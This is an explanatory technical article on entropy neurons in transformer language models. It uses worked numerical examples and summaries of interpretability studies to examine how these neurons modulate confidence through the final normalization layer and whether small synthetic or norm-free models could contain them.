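# Can small-vocabulary synthetic models contain entropy neurons? What the mechanism needs and how to test for it

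## How does an entropy neuron change confidence without changing the answer?

Entropy neurons are units in the last layer of a language model that raise or lower the model's confidence in its next word while rarely changing which word it ranks most likely. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) named them after entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) then explained much of how they work. Researchers who study the internals of neural networks are interested in them partly because they seem to help with calibration, the matching of confidence to accuracy. They are easy to miss because a common way to judge a neuron is to look at what it adds directly to each word's score, and these neurons add almost nothing.

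The known entropy neurons come from full language models such as GPT-2, whose vocabulary has 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words). In much interpretability research, experimenters instead train toy models on artificial data with perhaps ten or a hundred tokens, where they can control every detail. Whether such a model could contain an entropy neuron depends on what the mechanism needs.

### From the residual stream to a probability

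A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, takes in a sequence of tokens and outputs, at each position, a probability for every possible next token. It keeps a vector for each position, called the residual stream, and each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. The number of coordinates in the vector is the model's width, d, which is 768 in GPT-2 Small.

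A neuron is one unit in the feed-forward part of a layer, the part that handles each position separately. It computes a single number from the residual stream, its activation n, and adds n times w to the stream, where w is a vector of learned weights. Only n varies with the input, so the neuron always adds along the same direction. Researchers say that it "writes" in the direction w. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons in its last layer. No later layer can use what they write, so they affect the prediction only through the two operations that follow the last layer.

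The first operation is the final norm, which rescales the residual vector. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm:

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − mean(x)) / √(Var(x) + ε) + β

It subtracts the mean of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. Then it multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain γ and adds a learned shift β. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Meta's LLaMA models use a simpler variant, RMSNorm, which skips the mean subtraction and the shift:

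RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / √(mean(x²) + ε)

Both formulas divide every coordinate of the vector by the norm's scale, which is larger for longer vectors.

The unembedding, which follows the norm, is a matrix with one row per token and one column per coordinate. The score (logit) of token t is the dot product of its row uₜ with the normalized vector. A residual direction whose dot product with every row is zero has no direct effect on the logits. Softmax turns the logits z into probabilities, pₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(zₛ), where the sum runs over all tokens s. Adding the same number to every logit changes no probability. Multiplying every logit by a number between 0 and 1 flattens the distribution but keeps the order of the tokens, as raising a chatbot's "temperature" does. The entropy of the distribution, H = −Σ pₜ ln pₜ, is zero when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum, the logarithm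 of the vocabulary size, when all tokens are equally likely.

A last-layer neuron can therefore affect the output by writing in a direction that the unembedding maps to logits, which moves some logits relative to others. It can also lengthen the residual vector, so that normalization shrinks everything else in it. Most neurons work mainly by moving logits, but an entropy neuron works mainly through this shrinking.

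### A four-coordinate example

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and a width of four. Its final norm is RMSNorm with gains of 1 and a negligible ε. Its unembedding doubles each of the first three coordinates to get the matching token's logit, and ignores the fourth. The earlier layers produce the vector (a, 0, 0, 0), where a > 0, which favours the first token. A last-layer neuron with output vector (0, 0, 0, 1) then fires with activation n, and the residual vector becomes (a, 0, 0, n).

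The root mean square of that vector is √((a² + n²)/4). Dividing the first coordinate by it gives 2a/√(a² + n²), and the unembedding doubles this, so the first logit is

z₁ = 4a / √(a² + n²) = 4 / √(1 + (n/a)²)

The other two logits are zero whatever n is, and the first token's probability is exp(z₁) / (exp(z₁) + 2).

| Activation n | Norm's scale | First logit | Probability of first token | Probability of each other token | Entropy |
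|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50a | 4.00 | 0.965 | 0.018 | 0.18 |
| a | 0.71a | 2.83 | 0.894 | 0.053 | 0.41 |
| 3a | 1.58a | 1.26 | 0.639 | 0.180 | 0.90 |

The maximum entropy for three tokens is ln 3, or about 1.10, so the last row is most of the way to a uniform distribution. The first token is still the most likely in every row, and would be even at n = 100a, with a probability of about 0.34, because z₁ never reaches zero. The unembedding multiplies the neuron's own contribution by zero, so the division causes the whole change.

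An ordinary neuron could instead write the same amount, 3a, into the second coordinate. The vector (a, 3a, 0, 0) has the same length as (a, 0, 0, 3a), so the norm still divides it by 1.58a. But the logits are now 1.26, 3.79 and 0, which makes the second token the most likely, with a probability of about 0.91.

When n is zero, the first token gets 0.965 whether a is 1 or 1,000, because the norm discards the overall length of the vector. So in a model with a final norm, if the evidence for the leading token is the only thing in the vector, earlier layers cannot lower confidence by shrinking it. Some other coordinate has to grow relative to it. A neuron could add to the second and third coordinates, which would close the gap to the first, but it would act quite differently on a prediction in which the second token led. The unread direction is useful because adding length there, in the fourth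 coordinate, lowers confidence whichever token leads.

Training minimises the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Dilution by moving n from 0 to 3a raises the loss from 0.04 to 0.45 when the first token is correct, and lowers it from 4.04 to 1.71 when one of the others is correct. With these values, dilution reduces the average loss whenever the first token is correct less than about 85% of the time.

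The fourth coordinate lies in the exact null space, which here means all residual directions that change no output probability when the norm's scale stays fixed. In the example, this space also contains (1, 1, 1, 0), because writing in that direction adds the same number to all three logits, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. Large models have a looser, effective null space, made up of directions that the unembedding weights so weakly that their direct effect on the logits is negligible. Under LayerNorm, a null direction whose coordinates are all equal can't be used to change confidence, because subtracting the mean removes it before the norm computes its scale.

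LayerNorm also adds a shift β after dividing by the scale, so a larger scale shrinks the rest of the vector but leaves β unchanged. As the scale grows, the logits drift towards those that β alone produces rather than towards zero. In principle, this can change the top token even if the neuron's direction is exactly unread. RMSNorm has no shift, so changing the scale through an exactly unread direction cannot change the top token.

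### How the same direction can raise confidence

In the table, confidence peaks at n = 0, so if the fourth coordinate is zero before the last layer, a neuron that writes there can only lower confidence. But earlier neurons, attention and bias terms may already have written to that coordinate, in which case a neuron could raise confidence by moving it closer to zero.

Suppose the vector starts as (a, 0, 0, 3a), which gives the first token a probability of 0.639. A neuron that adds −2a to the fourth coordinate changes the vector to (a, 0, 0, a) and raises the probability to 0.894. Adding −3a sets the coordinate to zero and raises the probability to its maximum, 0.965. Adding −6a overshoots to (a, 0, 0, −3a) and returns the probability to 0.639, because the norm squares each coordinate, so the sign has no effect.

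A neuron that raises confidence in this way is an anti-entropy neuron. It removes length already in the unread direction, and can remove only what is there. Whether a neuron raises or lowers entropy therefore depends on both its own output and the offset already present. A positive push raises entropy when the offset is zero or positive, but lowers it when the offset is strongly negative, at least until the push has cancelled the offset.

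### How researchers found them

In *VISIT*, Katz and Belinkov (2023) described these neurons before anyone had connected them with confidence. They built a tool that draws a model's computation as a graph, used it on the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium, and noticed neurons that seemed to be active all the time. They checked this on factual prompts that the model answers correctly. In each of the last six layers, at least one of the 4,096 neurons ranked among the layer's 100 most active more than 85% of the time. These neurons had exceptionally long output vectors. Yet passing those vectors through the unembedding gave distributions closer to uniform than usual, suggesting that the neurons did not strongly promote any particular token. Katz and Belinkov guessed that the neurons served as a kind of regularization or as a constant bias on the residual stream, but they did not test this causally. A neuron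 that only added a constant could not adjust confidence from one token to the next, though it could supply the kind of constant offset that an anti-entropy neuron cancels.

Gurnee and colleagues found the same kind of neuron by examining weights. Developers usually train language models with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so a neuron's output vector should shrink unless its size helps the model predict text. They therefore ranked the neurons of a GPT-2 Medium replica by the size of their weights. Most of the largest responded to little more than the start of a text. The fifteenth, neuron 945 in the last layer, had the least varied effect on the logits of any neuron in the model. Since a last-layer neuron can influence only the output, this one appeared to do almost nothing despite its large weights.

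To find out what the neuron did, researchers fixed its activation at a series of values and compared the effects with those of 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Larger activations greatly increased the normalization layer's scale. The output's entropy rose, but the rank of the true next token hardly changed. The loss rose or fell depending on whether the model had been too cautious or too confident.

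The same replica contained a partner, neuron 2882 in the second-to-last layer. Its output vector points nearly opposite to that of neuron 945, with a cosine of −0.886 (−1 would be exactly opposite). Forcing its activation up lowered both the norm's scale and the entropy. Gurnee and colleagues do not spell this out, but the neuron must have been cancelling something, because adding one vector to another shortens the sum only if the two point partly in opposite directions. Some of its effect could also have passed through the last layer's response to it. A replica of GPT-2 Small contained a more striking pair.

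This was good evidence that such neurons can regulate confidence, but weaker evidence that models use them that way. The random neurons in the comparison excluded the top tenth by weight size, so the test does not cleanly separate the effect of the direction of neuron 945's output from the effect of its size. Forcing an activation also takes the neuron outside its normal range, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that the experiment does not show that the model uses the neuron as a general uncertainty mechanism. They also saw cases in which a higher activation lowered entropy. A negative offset in the residual stream would produce this effect, but they did not trace its cause.

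### Measuring the route through the norm

Stolfo and colleagues used four measures to test whether the effect works through the norm. Two come from the weights alone and two from running the model.

LogitVar describes how unevenly a neuron pushes the tokens. For a neuron with output vector w,

LogitVar(w) = variance, over all tokens t, of (uₜ · w) / (‖uₜ‖ ‖w‖)

The fraction is the cosine between the neuron's vector w and the unembedding row of token t. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini et al., 2025) gives the formula in this token-by-token form. LogitVar uses the variance across tokens because adding the same amount to every token's logit doesn't change the softmax output. Dividing by the two lengths makes LogitVar depend only on direction, so researchers have to check the length of w separately.

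The null-space fraction, ρ, asks how much of w lies in the unread directions:

ρ = ‖projection of w onto the null space‖ / ‖w‖

ρ runs from 0 to 1. In a large model, researchers have to choose where the effective null space begins. Stolfo and colleagues used the 12 directions that the unembedding reads most weakly (its bottom singular vectors) for GPT-2 Small, and 40 for LLaMA2 7B. Before measuring, they subtracted the average row from the unembedding, which removes any shift common to all logits, since softmax ignores it. After the same subtraction in the four-coordinate model, the neuron that writes to the fourth coordinate has a LogitVar of 0 and a ρ of 1. A neuron that writes only to the second coordinate has a LogitVar of 1/3. Its ρ is 0.58 rather than 0 because part of its vector lies along (1, 1, 1, 0), which the subtraction puts in the null space.

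The other two measures require ablating the neuron, which here means setting its activation to its average over a sample of text. The total effect is the average absolute change in the loss when the norm recomputes its scale after the ablation. The direct effect is the same average when the norm still divides by the scale from before the ablation.

TE = average of |loss before − loss after ablation|

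DE = average of |loss before − loss after ablation, with the old scale|

Suppose the neuron in the worked example has an average activation of a, but fires at 3a on a token where the first answer is correct. Ablation raises the probability from 0.639 to 0.894 and lowers the loss by 0.34, which counts towards the total effect (TE). If the scale is held at 1.58a, the logits do not change and the direct effect (DE) is zero. Stolfo and colleagues use 1 − DE/TE as the share of a neuron's effect that the norm mediates, which here is 1. The measure is a little rough because DE and TE both average absolute changes, so DE need not be a part of TE. The share turns negative if the norm's response offsets a direct effect. The measure's advantage is that it picks out neurons whose direct effect is small. Selecting by the size of the norm's contribution alone would also pick out a neuron with a long output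 vector that strongly promoted one token.

The main test compared six selected last-layer neurons in GPT-2 Small, which had long output vectors and low LogitVar, with 100 randomly chosen neurons on 25,600 tokens of C4, a large corpus of web text. Total and direct effects differed substantially for the six selected neurons but not significantly for the random ones. For some of the six, the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total.

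Part of this result follows from how the neurons were selected. Neurons with a low LogitVar push all tokens about equally, so their direct effect should be weak. It is more informative that their total effect was still large and mostly disappeared when the scale was held fixed. A comparison across all the neurons in the last layer is less affected by selection, because it does not start from six hand-picked neurons. In that comparison, the neurons with the highest ρ also had the largest norm-mediated share.

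The pattern also appeared in other models, but its strength varied. The norm accounted for roughly 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Microsoft's Phi-2, but only about 30 to 40% in Google's Gemma 2B and in Pythia, a family of models that EleutherAI built for research. Most of the effect in Gemma and Pythia is therefore direct, so their neurons fit the worked example less well. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that differences in architecture and training settings explain the variation, but they have not identified which ones are responsible. LLaMA2 uses RMSNorm, so its result also shows that the mechanism does not need LayerNorm's mean subtraction.

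The later study also examined what the neurons do on ordinary text, which the earlier study's forced activations could not show. The strongest example in GPT-2 Small is neuron 2378. Preventing its activation from rising above its average lowered the loss slightly on tokens that the model had predicted correctly and raised it considerably on tokens where the model had been confidently wrong. In one passage, the model assigns a high probability to the wrong continuation, "otherapy", after "Mes". The neuron is active at that point and reduces the loss from the mistake. It also responds strongly to repeated text, where a model can easily become too confident that the repetition will continue.

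### Does the answer really stay the same?

Entropy neurons mostly leave the model's answer unchanged. Stolfo and colleagues ablated last-layer neurons of LLaMA2 7B one at a time over 4,000 tokens and found a group whose ablation shifted the output's entropy but rarely changed its top token. Tighidet and colleagues looked for exceptions in a setting that should produce them. They gave models a false statement, such as that Kentucky's official language is Japanese, followed by an unfinished repetition of it, and recorded whether the model copied the false answer or gave the one it had learned in training. Then they ablated a small set of entropy neurons, 12 in Microsoft's Phi-1.5.

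Where Phi-1.5 originally gave the answer it learned in training, ablating entropy neurons switched 0.4% of cases to the copied answer, compared with 0.2% for random sets of neurons of the same size. Where it originally gave neither answer, 2.5% switched to the copied answer, compared with 0.3% for random sets. The top answer is stable in the great majority of cases, but ablating entropy neurons changes it more often than ablating random ones. Pure rescaling cannot reorder logits, so the switches must come from some other effect, such as a weak direct push on the logits or a learned shift like β. They should be most likely where two answers were nearly tied.

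Tighidet and colleagues report that in Llama-3-8B, neurons with low LogitVar and high ρ have short output vectors compared with the rest of the layer. Researchers first noticed entropy neurons in GPT-2 because of their long output vectors. Length remains a useful hint, but it cannot be part of the definition.

Stolfo and colleagues describe other neurons, called token-frequency neurons, that change confidence without using the norm. These neurons change the logits directly, moving the output towards or away from the overall token frequencies in the training text. A model that falls back on common words when it has little information about the next token becomes less confident this way, without needing an unread direction. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) treats both kinds of neuron as output-level calibration. It separates them from the question of how a model arrives at the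 confidence it reports in words, such as "I am 80% sure", which may involve an entirely different process.

### What happens after pre-training

After training a language model on raw text, companies usually train it further on example answers and human preferences before releasing it. This post-training is known to change how confident the model is. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether entropy neurons account for the change. They took the quarter of neurons with the longest vectors in each model's last layer and selected the ten of these with the lowest LogitVar. They then compared the lists from base models with those from their post-trained versions.

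The lists were nearly the same. Llama-3.1-8B shared all ten neurons with a version fine-tuned only on example answers, and eight with the Instruct model. Mistral-7B shared eight and nine, respectively, and Llama-2-7B shared nine with its Instruct version. The shared neurons also had very similar weight sizes and LogitVar before and after the fine-tuning. Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons cannot explain the differences in confidence.

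That goes further than the evidence. Post-training starts from the base model's weights, so if it moves the last layer only a little, the same neurons will top the list even if they now behave differently. The weights show where a neuron writes, but its activation depends on its input from earlier layers, and Du and colleagues neither recorded activations nor ablated anything. Their result does support the claim that these neurons are already in place when pre-training ends. Researchers who want to watch them form should therefore study ordinary next-token training, which is also how experimenters usually train small synthetic models.

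### The conditions

The worked example shows that the mechanism needs a final norm whose scale depends on the length of the residual vector, and a direction that the unembedding maps to little or no change in the logits and that the norm does not remove by subtracting the mean. If the scale were constant, adding length in that direction would have little or no effect on the output. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that ablating these neurons in versions of GPT-2 without LayerNorm barely changes the loss.

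Those are conditions on the architecture and the weights. The neuron also needs a signal in the residual stream about how reliable the current prediction is, and the data must make it useful to respond to that signal. If every prediction should have the same degree of confidence, a fixed gain in the norm or larger weights in the unembedding can set it, and there is no benefit in learning a neuron that adjusts it from token to token.

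## Can the mechanism exist without a final normalization layer?

An entropy neuron cannot work in a model whose logits depend linearly on the residual stream. Suppose a model has no final norm, so that the unembedding U multiplies the residual vector x directly. A last-layer neuron with output vector w and activation n then produces the logits

z = U(x + nw) = Ux + n·Uw

If w lies in the exact null space, the last term changes no probability, so the neuron has no effect however strongly it fires. In the four-coordinate example without the norm, the logits are 2a, 0 and 0 whatever the neuron writes to the fourth coordinate. A fixed gain or shift before the unembedding would not help, because the map would still be linear apart from a constant.

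Without a final normalization layer, a neuron that writes into the effective null space of a larger model would still affect the logits slightly. But its contribution, n·Uw, raises or lowers the logits of particular tokens, and doesn't flatten the distribution regardless of which token is most likely. To do that, n would have to change a factor that multiplies everything else in the stream, and a linear readout has no such factor.

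### The norm also rules out a simpler way to hedge

A model without a final norm has less need for entropy neurons, because it can lower its confidence by writing a shorter prediction vector. If we remove the norm from the example, the first logit is 2a, and the first token's probability is 0.965 when a is 2, 0.894 when a is 1.41, and 0.639 when a is 0.63. The entropy neuron produced the same three probabilities with RMSNorm in place, where changing a alone has no effect.

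Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, prove a general version of this contrast. They take the gradient of the loss with respect to the last residual vector h and ask how much of it points along h itself, since only that part can change the vector's length to first order. With a final norm (and ignoring ε) the answer is none, because the norm discards the vector's length. Without the norm, whenever the correct token leads the runner-up by a margin m and has probability p,

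⟨∇loss, h⟩ ≤ −(1 − p)m

The negative sign means that a training step makes the vector longer and the prediction more confident.

Their inequality covers tokens that the model already predicts correctly, but the calculation extends easily to a context that several tokens can follow. If token t follows with frequency qₜ, the average of the same dot product is Σ(pₜ − qₜ)zₜ. In the example only the first logit differs from zero, so this is (p₁ − q₁)z₁. Training lengthens the vector when the model gives the first token too little probability and shortens it when the model gives too much, so the length settles where p₁ equals q₁. A model without a final norm could therefore in principle learn the right confidence for each context through length alone. A final norm removes that option, which leaves more of the confidence adjustment to an entropy neuron.

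No single neuron could do the shortening for every prediction, because each neuron writes along only one direction. Instead, every component that contributes to the prediction would have to write less. A search of such a model for a confidence neuron might therefore find none, even if the model were well calibrated.

Even in models with a final norm, shortening the residual vector can still lower the logits because of the constant ε. This happens only when the root mean square of the vector is not much larger than √ε, which is about 0.003 for a typical ε of 0.00001.

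### Taking LayerNorm out of GPT-2

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Luca Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm from all four sizes of GPT-2 after training. Removing every norm at once broke the models, so they replaced them one at a time during a short fine-tuning run. The replacement, which they call FakeLN, divides by a constant:

FakeLN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − mean(x)) / σ̄ + β

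Here σ̄ is the average standard deviation of the residual vectors in a batch, frozen at replacement. Stolfo and colleagues similarly fix the scale when they measure a neuron's direct effect, but they use each token's own scale and fix it only during the measurement.

In GPT-2 Medium, the replacements began at step 20 with the norms before the feed-forward layers, continued through the attention norms, and ended with the final norm at step 188. Fine-tuning continued to step 500, at about half a million tokens per step. To keep fine-tuning stable, Baroni and colleagues penalized differences between positions in the standard deviation of the last residual vector. They also fine-tuned a "vanilla" control that kept LayerNorm and had no penalty, using the same number of steps and the same learning-rate schedule.

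The models performed nearly as well without LayerNorm. On held-out text from OpenWebText, the fine-tuning corpus, the original GPT-2 Medium had a loss of 2.81, the vanilla control 2.74, and the model without LayerNorm 2.76. Across the four sizes, the models without LayerNorm had losses 0.01 to 0.07 higher than their controls. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap.

Confidence changed more than the loss did. The mean entropy of GPT-2 Medium's output fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) rose to 0.034. The paper prints the original model's error as 0.0019 but gives an interval of 0.018 to 0.020, so the intended figure is presumably 0.019. If so, the error nearly doubled rather than rising eighteenfold.

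Baroni and colleagues identified entropy neurons by dividing the length of each neuron's output vector by its LogitVar. The same three neurons (1083, 1108 and 3144) ranked highest in the original, vanilla and LayerNorm-free versions of GPT-2 Medium. Fixing all three at their average activations lowered the original model's entropy by just over 3% while changing its loss by only 0.1%. The effect was weaker in the vanilla control, and in the model without LayerNorm, neither entropy nor loss changed.

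The algebra made that last result almost certain, but it shows that the remaining direct effect of these neurons is negligible in practice, and that fine-tuning did not turn them towards directions that affect the logits through the unembedding. They kept their long output vectors and low LogitVar. Someone who examined only the weights of the LayerNorm-free model would therefore find three apparent entropy neurons, even though all three are inert.

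### Why the disabled neurons do not explain all of the overconfidence

Silencing the top three entropy neurons in the original GPT-2 Medium lowers its entropy of 2.86 by a little over 3%, or about 0.09. Removing LayerNorm lowered entropy by 0.33. If the effects carry over from one model to the other, the three neurons account for roughly a quarter of that drop. Other entropy neurons could account for some of the rest.

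Fine-tuning itself may account for another part, because the drop compares the LayerNorm-free model with the original and not with the vanilla control. GPT-2 XL, where Baroni and colleagues report all three versions, shows why the control matters:

| GPT-2 XL | Loss | Mean entropy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.542 | 2.396 | 0.022 |
| Vanilla fine-tuned | 2.540 | 2.358 | 0.022 |
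| Without LayerNorm | 2.568 | 2.381 | 0.025 |

Fine-tuning with LayerNorm lowered entropy more than fine-tuning without it, but the LayerNorm-free model is still the worst calibrated of the three. Average entropy is therefore a poor guide to calibration, because a model can keep the same average while being confident about the wrong predictions.

A test on GPT-2 Small separates the two more directly. Baroni and colleagues silenced the top three neurons in the vanilla control, and its mean entropy fell to about 2.785, matching the LayerNorm-free model. Its loss was still about 0.06 lower than that model's. They infer that the overconfidence has causes beyond the disabled neurons, and suggest that attention and feed-forward layers throughout the network handle inputs of varying size poorly. That is plausible, but poorer predictions could also raise the loss without any change in confidence.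 The two models' losses on similar text differed by about 0.064 before the neurons were silenced, so silencing them barely reduced the gap.

The final norm also limits confidence, even without entropy neurons. RMSNorm with gains of 1 always outputs a vector of length √d, so no logit can exceed √d times the length of its unembedding row. In the four-coordinate example, that limit is 4. Without a norm, logits have no such limit, so the loss on a single token can be enormous. The LayerNorm-free version of GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130 on the Pile, a large mixed corpus, although its median loss was an ordinary 1.09. Three of the 10,000 samples caused the high average, with losses of up to about five million on single tokens. All three contained control characters or whitespace tokens that never occur in OpenWebText.

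The same work shows that a changing scale also matters for components other than entropy neurons. Direct logit attribution is a common way to estimate what a component adds to a token's logit. It passes the component's output through the unembedding, with the norm's scale fixed at its value when every component is present. Baroni and colleagues compared this estimate with the effect of removing the component and letting the norm recompute. For the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, the average error was 49% of the average size of the true effect, with a confidence interval from 30% to 66%. In the LayerNorm-free version it was exactly zero. The comparison uses the logit of the correct token, so any shift common to all tokens counts as error even though softmax ignores it. Even so, the large error for ordinary heads suggests that writing to the residual stream routinely changes the scale as a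 side effect, whereas entropy neurons have little effect besides changing the scale.

### Would a model trained without the norm learn something else?

The GPT-2 experiment started from weights trained with LayerNorm and ran for only about 300 steps without the final norm, so it gives little evidence about what a model would have learned in the mechanism's place. The penalty on uneven lengths makes the experiment even less informative, because a norm-free model could hedge by varying those lengths. GPT-2 XL had a tenth of Medium's penalty weight and lost less calibration, but the two models also differ in size and schedule.

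The penalty could keep null-space neurons useful for a reason unrelated to the output. If a model shortened the part of its vector that affects the output, it could avoid the penalty by adding the missing length in a direction that has no effect on the output. A neuron that added this length would look like an entropy neuron in the weights, but silencing it would change no prediction. This possibility follows from the form of the penalty, but nobody has reported such a neuron.

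Kanavalau and colleagues came closer to training without a norm in their tapering experiments. They trained models of 1 to 30 million parameters on TinyStories, a corpus of simple children's stories, with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens. Each model started with ordinary RMSNorm. After the first 5% of training, the tapered norms gradually became fixed linear rescalings that didn't depend on the token. One version tapered only the norms inside the layers and kept the final norm, while another tapered every norm.

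When the final norm went with nothing to replace it, the logits grew rapidly, as the inequality predicts. Larger logits need not mean overconfidence, since the growth may include shifts that softmax ignores. A penalty that held the last residual vector near one fixed length suppressed most of the growth. With that penalty in both versions, losing the final norm as well as the internal ones cost almost nothing:

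| Model size | All norms kept | Only final norm kept | No norms left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.154 | 2.185 | 2.193 |
| 3 million | 1.756 | 1.783 | 1.787 |
| 9 million | 1.462 | 1.484 | 1.484 |
| 30 million | 1.277 | 1.286 | 1.287 |

The numbers are validation losses averaged over six runs, except that the average for the 9-million model without norms excludes one run that went badly. A final scale that varies from token to token therefore lowered the loss by at most 0.008 in these models. Entropy neurons could still matter for calibration. Silencing three of them in GPT-2 Medium changed the loss by only about 0.003, so removing the whole mechanism might produce a difference no larger than 0.008.

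### Which replacements keep a shared scale?

*LENS* (2026) writes LayerNorm and its alternatives in a single form, a(x) ⊙ x + b(x), where a(x) holds one multiplier per coordinate. The entropy-neuron mechanism depends on whether writing to one coordinate changes the multipliers of the others. This happens in LayerNorm and RMSNorm because every multiplier is divided by the norm's scale. SeeDNorm, a recent extension of RMSNorm that *LENS* describes, adds an input-dependent gain but keeps that division. FakeLN and a fully tapered norm have constant multipliers, so they give a linear readout.

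Dynamic Tanh is a harder case. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, replaced every norm in a transformer, including the final one, with

DyT(x) = γ ⊙ tanh(αx) + β

where α is a single learned number. The tanh function squashes large values towards 1 or −1, and it acts on each coordinate separately. The replacement works well in large models. LLaMA models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, trained on 200 billion tokens, finished within 0.01 of the loss of their RMSNorm counterparts. Some squashing does seem necessary, since image models diverged during training when Zhu and colleagues put a plain linear function in its place. Chen, Lu and colleagues, in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, later proposed Derf, which uses the similar S-shaped function erf(αx + s) with a learned shift s. In a GPT-2 of 124 million parameters, Derf matched LayerNorm's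 validation loss of 2.94, while Dynamic Tanh reached 2.97.

Stollenwerk (2025), in *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions*, shows exactly what the elementwise versions give up. Let y be the output of RMSNorm without gains or ε, for a vector x with d coordinates. The effect of coordinate j of the input on coordinate i of the output is

∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ = (√d / ‖x‖)(δᵢⱼ − yᵢyⱼ/d)

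where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i equals j and 0 otherwise. Stollenwerk derives the tanh function from this equation by setting the terms with i ≠ j to zero and replacing ‖x‖ with a constant. An entropy neuron needs both of the things that this derivation discards. When it writes to an unread coordinate j, it affects the readable coordinate i only through −yᵢyⱼ/d.

The same term also affects learning. It is zero when yⱼ is zero, so if nothing has yet been written to the unread coordinate, a small write there has no first-order effect on the output. Training can reinforce the neuron only if that coordinate already has some offset or a step is large enough for the curvature to matter. Random initial weights would normally supply an offset.

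Stollenwerk derives a second elementwise function, which squashes xᵢ by dividing it by √(β + xᵢ²), where the constant β stands in for all the other coordinates. In a simulation with 100 coordinates, it reproduced RMSNorm's effect on very large values far more closely than tanh did. But this match is only for the large coordinate itself. Because β is constant, the other coordinates do not shrink in response, and an entropy neuron depends on that shrinkage.

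Under Dynamic Tanh or Derf, a neuron that writes only to a coordinate the unembedding gives zero weight has no effect. A direction that mixes several coordinates can have an effect, because the squashing function is nonlinear. In the four-coordinate example, a linear readout turns the direction (1, 1, 1, 0) into an equal shift in all three logits, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose tanh replaces RMSNorm, with α = 1 and a = 1, and the gains are chosen so that the first token's logit leads by 4 when the neuron is silent. If the neuron adds 1 to each of the first three coordinates, all three move into the flat part of the curve and the lead falls to 1.06. Adding 2 reduces it to 0.16. The first token's probability drops from 0.965 to 0.59 and then to 0.37, but it remains the most likely token.

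This route lowers confidence through saturation, without a shared scale. It preserves the order of the tokens here because each token has its own coordinate and tanh never reverses the order of two values. In a model whose tokens share coordinates, saturation could reorder them. Whether trained models use this route is an open question, and the losses that Zhu and colleagues report are too coarse to answer it, for the same reason as in the tapering experiments.

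Another family of designs constrains the shared scale more strictly. In *nGPT* (2024), Loshchilov and colleagues keep every hidden state at length 1, along with the rows and columns of the weight matrices. The logits are then dot products between −1 and 1, multiplied by a learned scale for each token. *Training nGPT* (2026) extends the design to large models that combine attention with Mamba-2 layers, a type of recurrent layer. Because the hidden state's length is fixed, increasing its component in an unread direction shrinks its other components, so dilution remains possible.

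But nGPT also normalizes the output of each feed-forward layer before moving the hidden state towards it by a learned step. A neuron in the last layer therefore controls only its share of that layer's output, and the step size limits how much the neuron can dilute the prediction. The learned token scales are the same for every input, so they cannot adjust confidence from one context to the next.

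The last column of this table is a deduction from the formulas. "Unread" there covers the whole exact null space.

| Final operation | Shared scale that varies with the input | Can an unread write change confidence? |
|---|---|---|
| None, or a constant scale | No | No |
| LayerNorm | Yes | Yes, unless the write is equal in all coordinates |
| RMSNorm, SeeDNorm | Yes | Yes |
| Dynamic Tanh, Derf | No | Only by saturating coordinates that the unembedding reads |
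| Unit-length states (nGPT) | Yes | Yes, within the limit of the learned step |

The norms inside the layers cannot replace a missing final norm, because a last-layer neuron's output does not pass through them. The original transformer design has no separate final norm, but it normalizes after each sublayer, so its last internal norm comes directly before the output and serves as one.

### Normalization and confidence in tasks with two answers

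*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) gives the clearest small example of a norm setting confidence. It presents transformers with hand-chosen weights for two tasks on strings of 0s and 1s. In PARITY, the model decides whether a string has an odd number of 1s, and in FIRST, it decides whether the string starts with a 1. The model outputs one logit s, which a sigmoid turns into the probability 1/(1 + exp(−s)) of answering yes. This is the same as a softmax over two tokens with logits s and 0.

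Michael Hahn had proved that changing one symbol in a string of length n can change a transformer's output by only about 1/n, under assumptions that exclude a norm with ε = 0. The constructions without a norm show the effect. For FIRST,

s = ±½ · exp(c) / (exp(c) + n − 1)

where c sets how strongly the model attends to the first symbol, and the sign gives the answer. With c = 1 and n = 100, the correct answer gets a probability of just 0.503. For PARITY the logit is smaller still, shrinking with n². Both models are right on every string, but their cross-entropy approaches 1 bit, the value for random guessing.

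Chiang and Cholak then add a layer that clears every coordinate of the vector except two, which hold s and −s. LayerNorm with ε = 0 turns these into √(d/2) and −√(d/2), in an order that depends on the sign of s, however small s is. A single output weight can then make the model arbitrarily confident. With ε above zero, the normalized value is s / √(2s²/d + ε), which is close to s/√ε for very small s. If ε is 0.00001, LayerNorm multiplies such a small logit by about 316, but the result still shrinks as the string gets longer.

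Their measurements on 1,000 random strings of each length agree with this. Without normalization, the cross-entropy quickly approaches 1 bit as the strings get longer. With normalization and ε above zero, it is lower but still rises with length, and with ε equal to zero it does not depend on length.

These models contain no entropy neuron in the sense that matters for language models. In the versions without a norm, the weights of the last feed-forward layer are all zero. The neurons in the added layer are more like anti-entropy neurons, because they clear coordinates that the output ignores, which raises confidence through the norm. But they clear those coordinates completely for every string, so with ε = 0 the confidence always ends at the same value. Every string has a definite answer, so the confidence does not need to vary.

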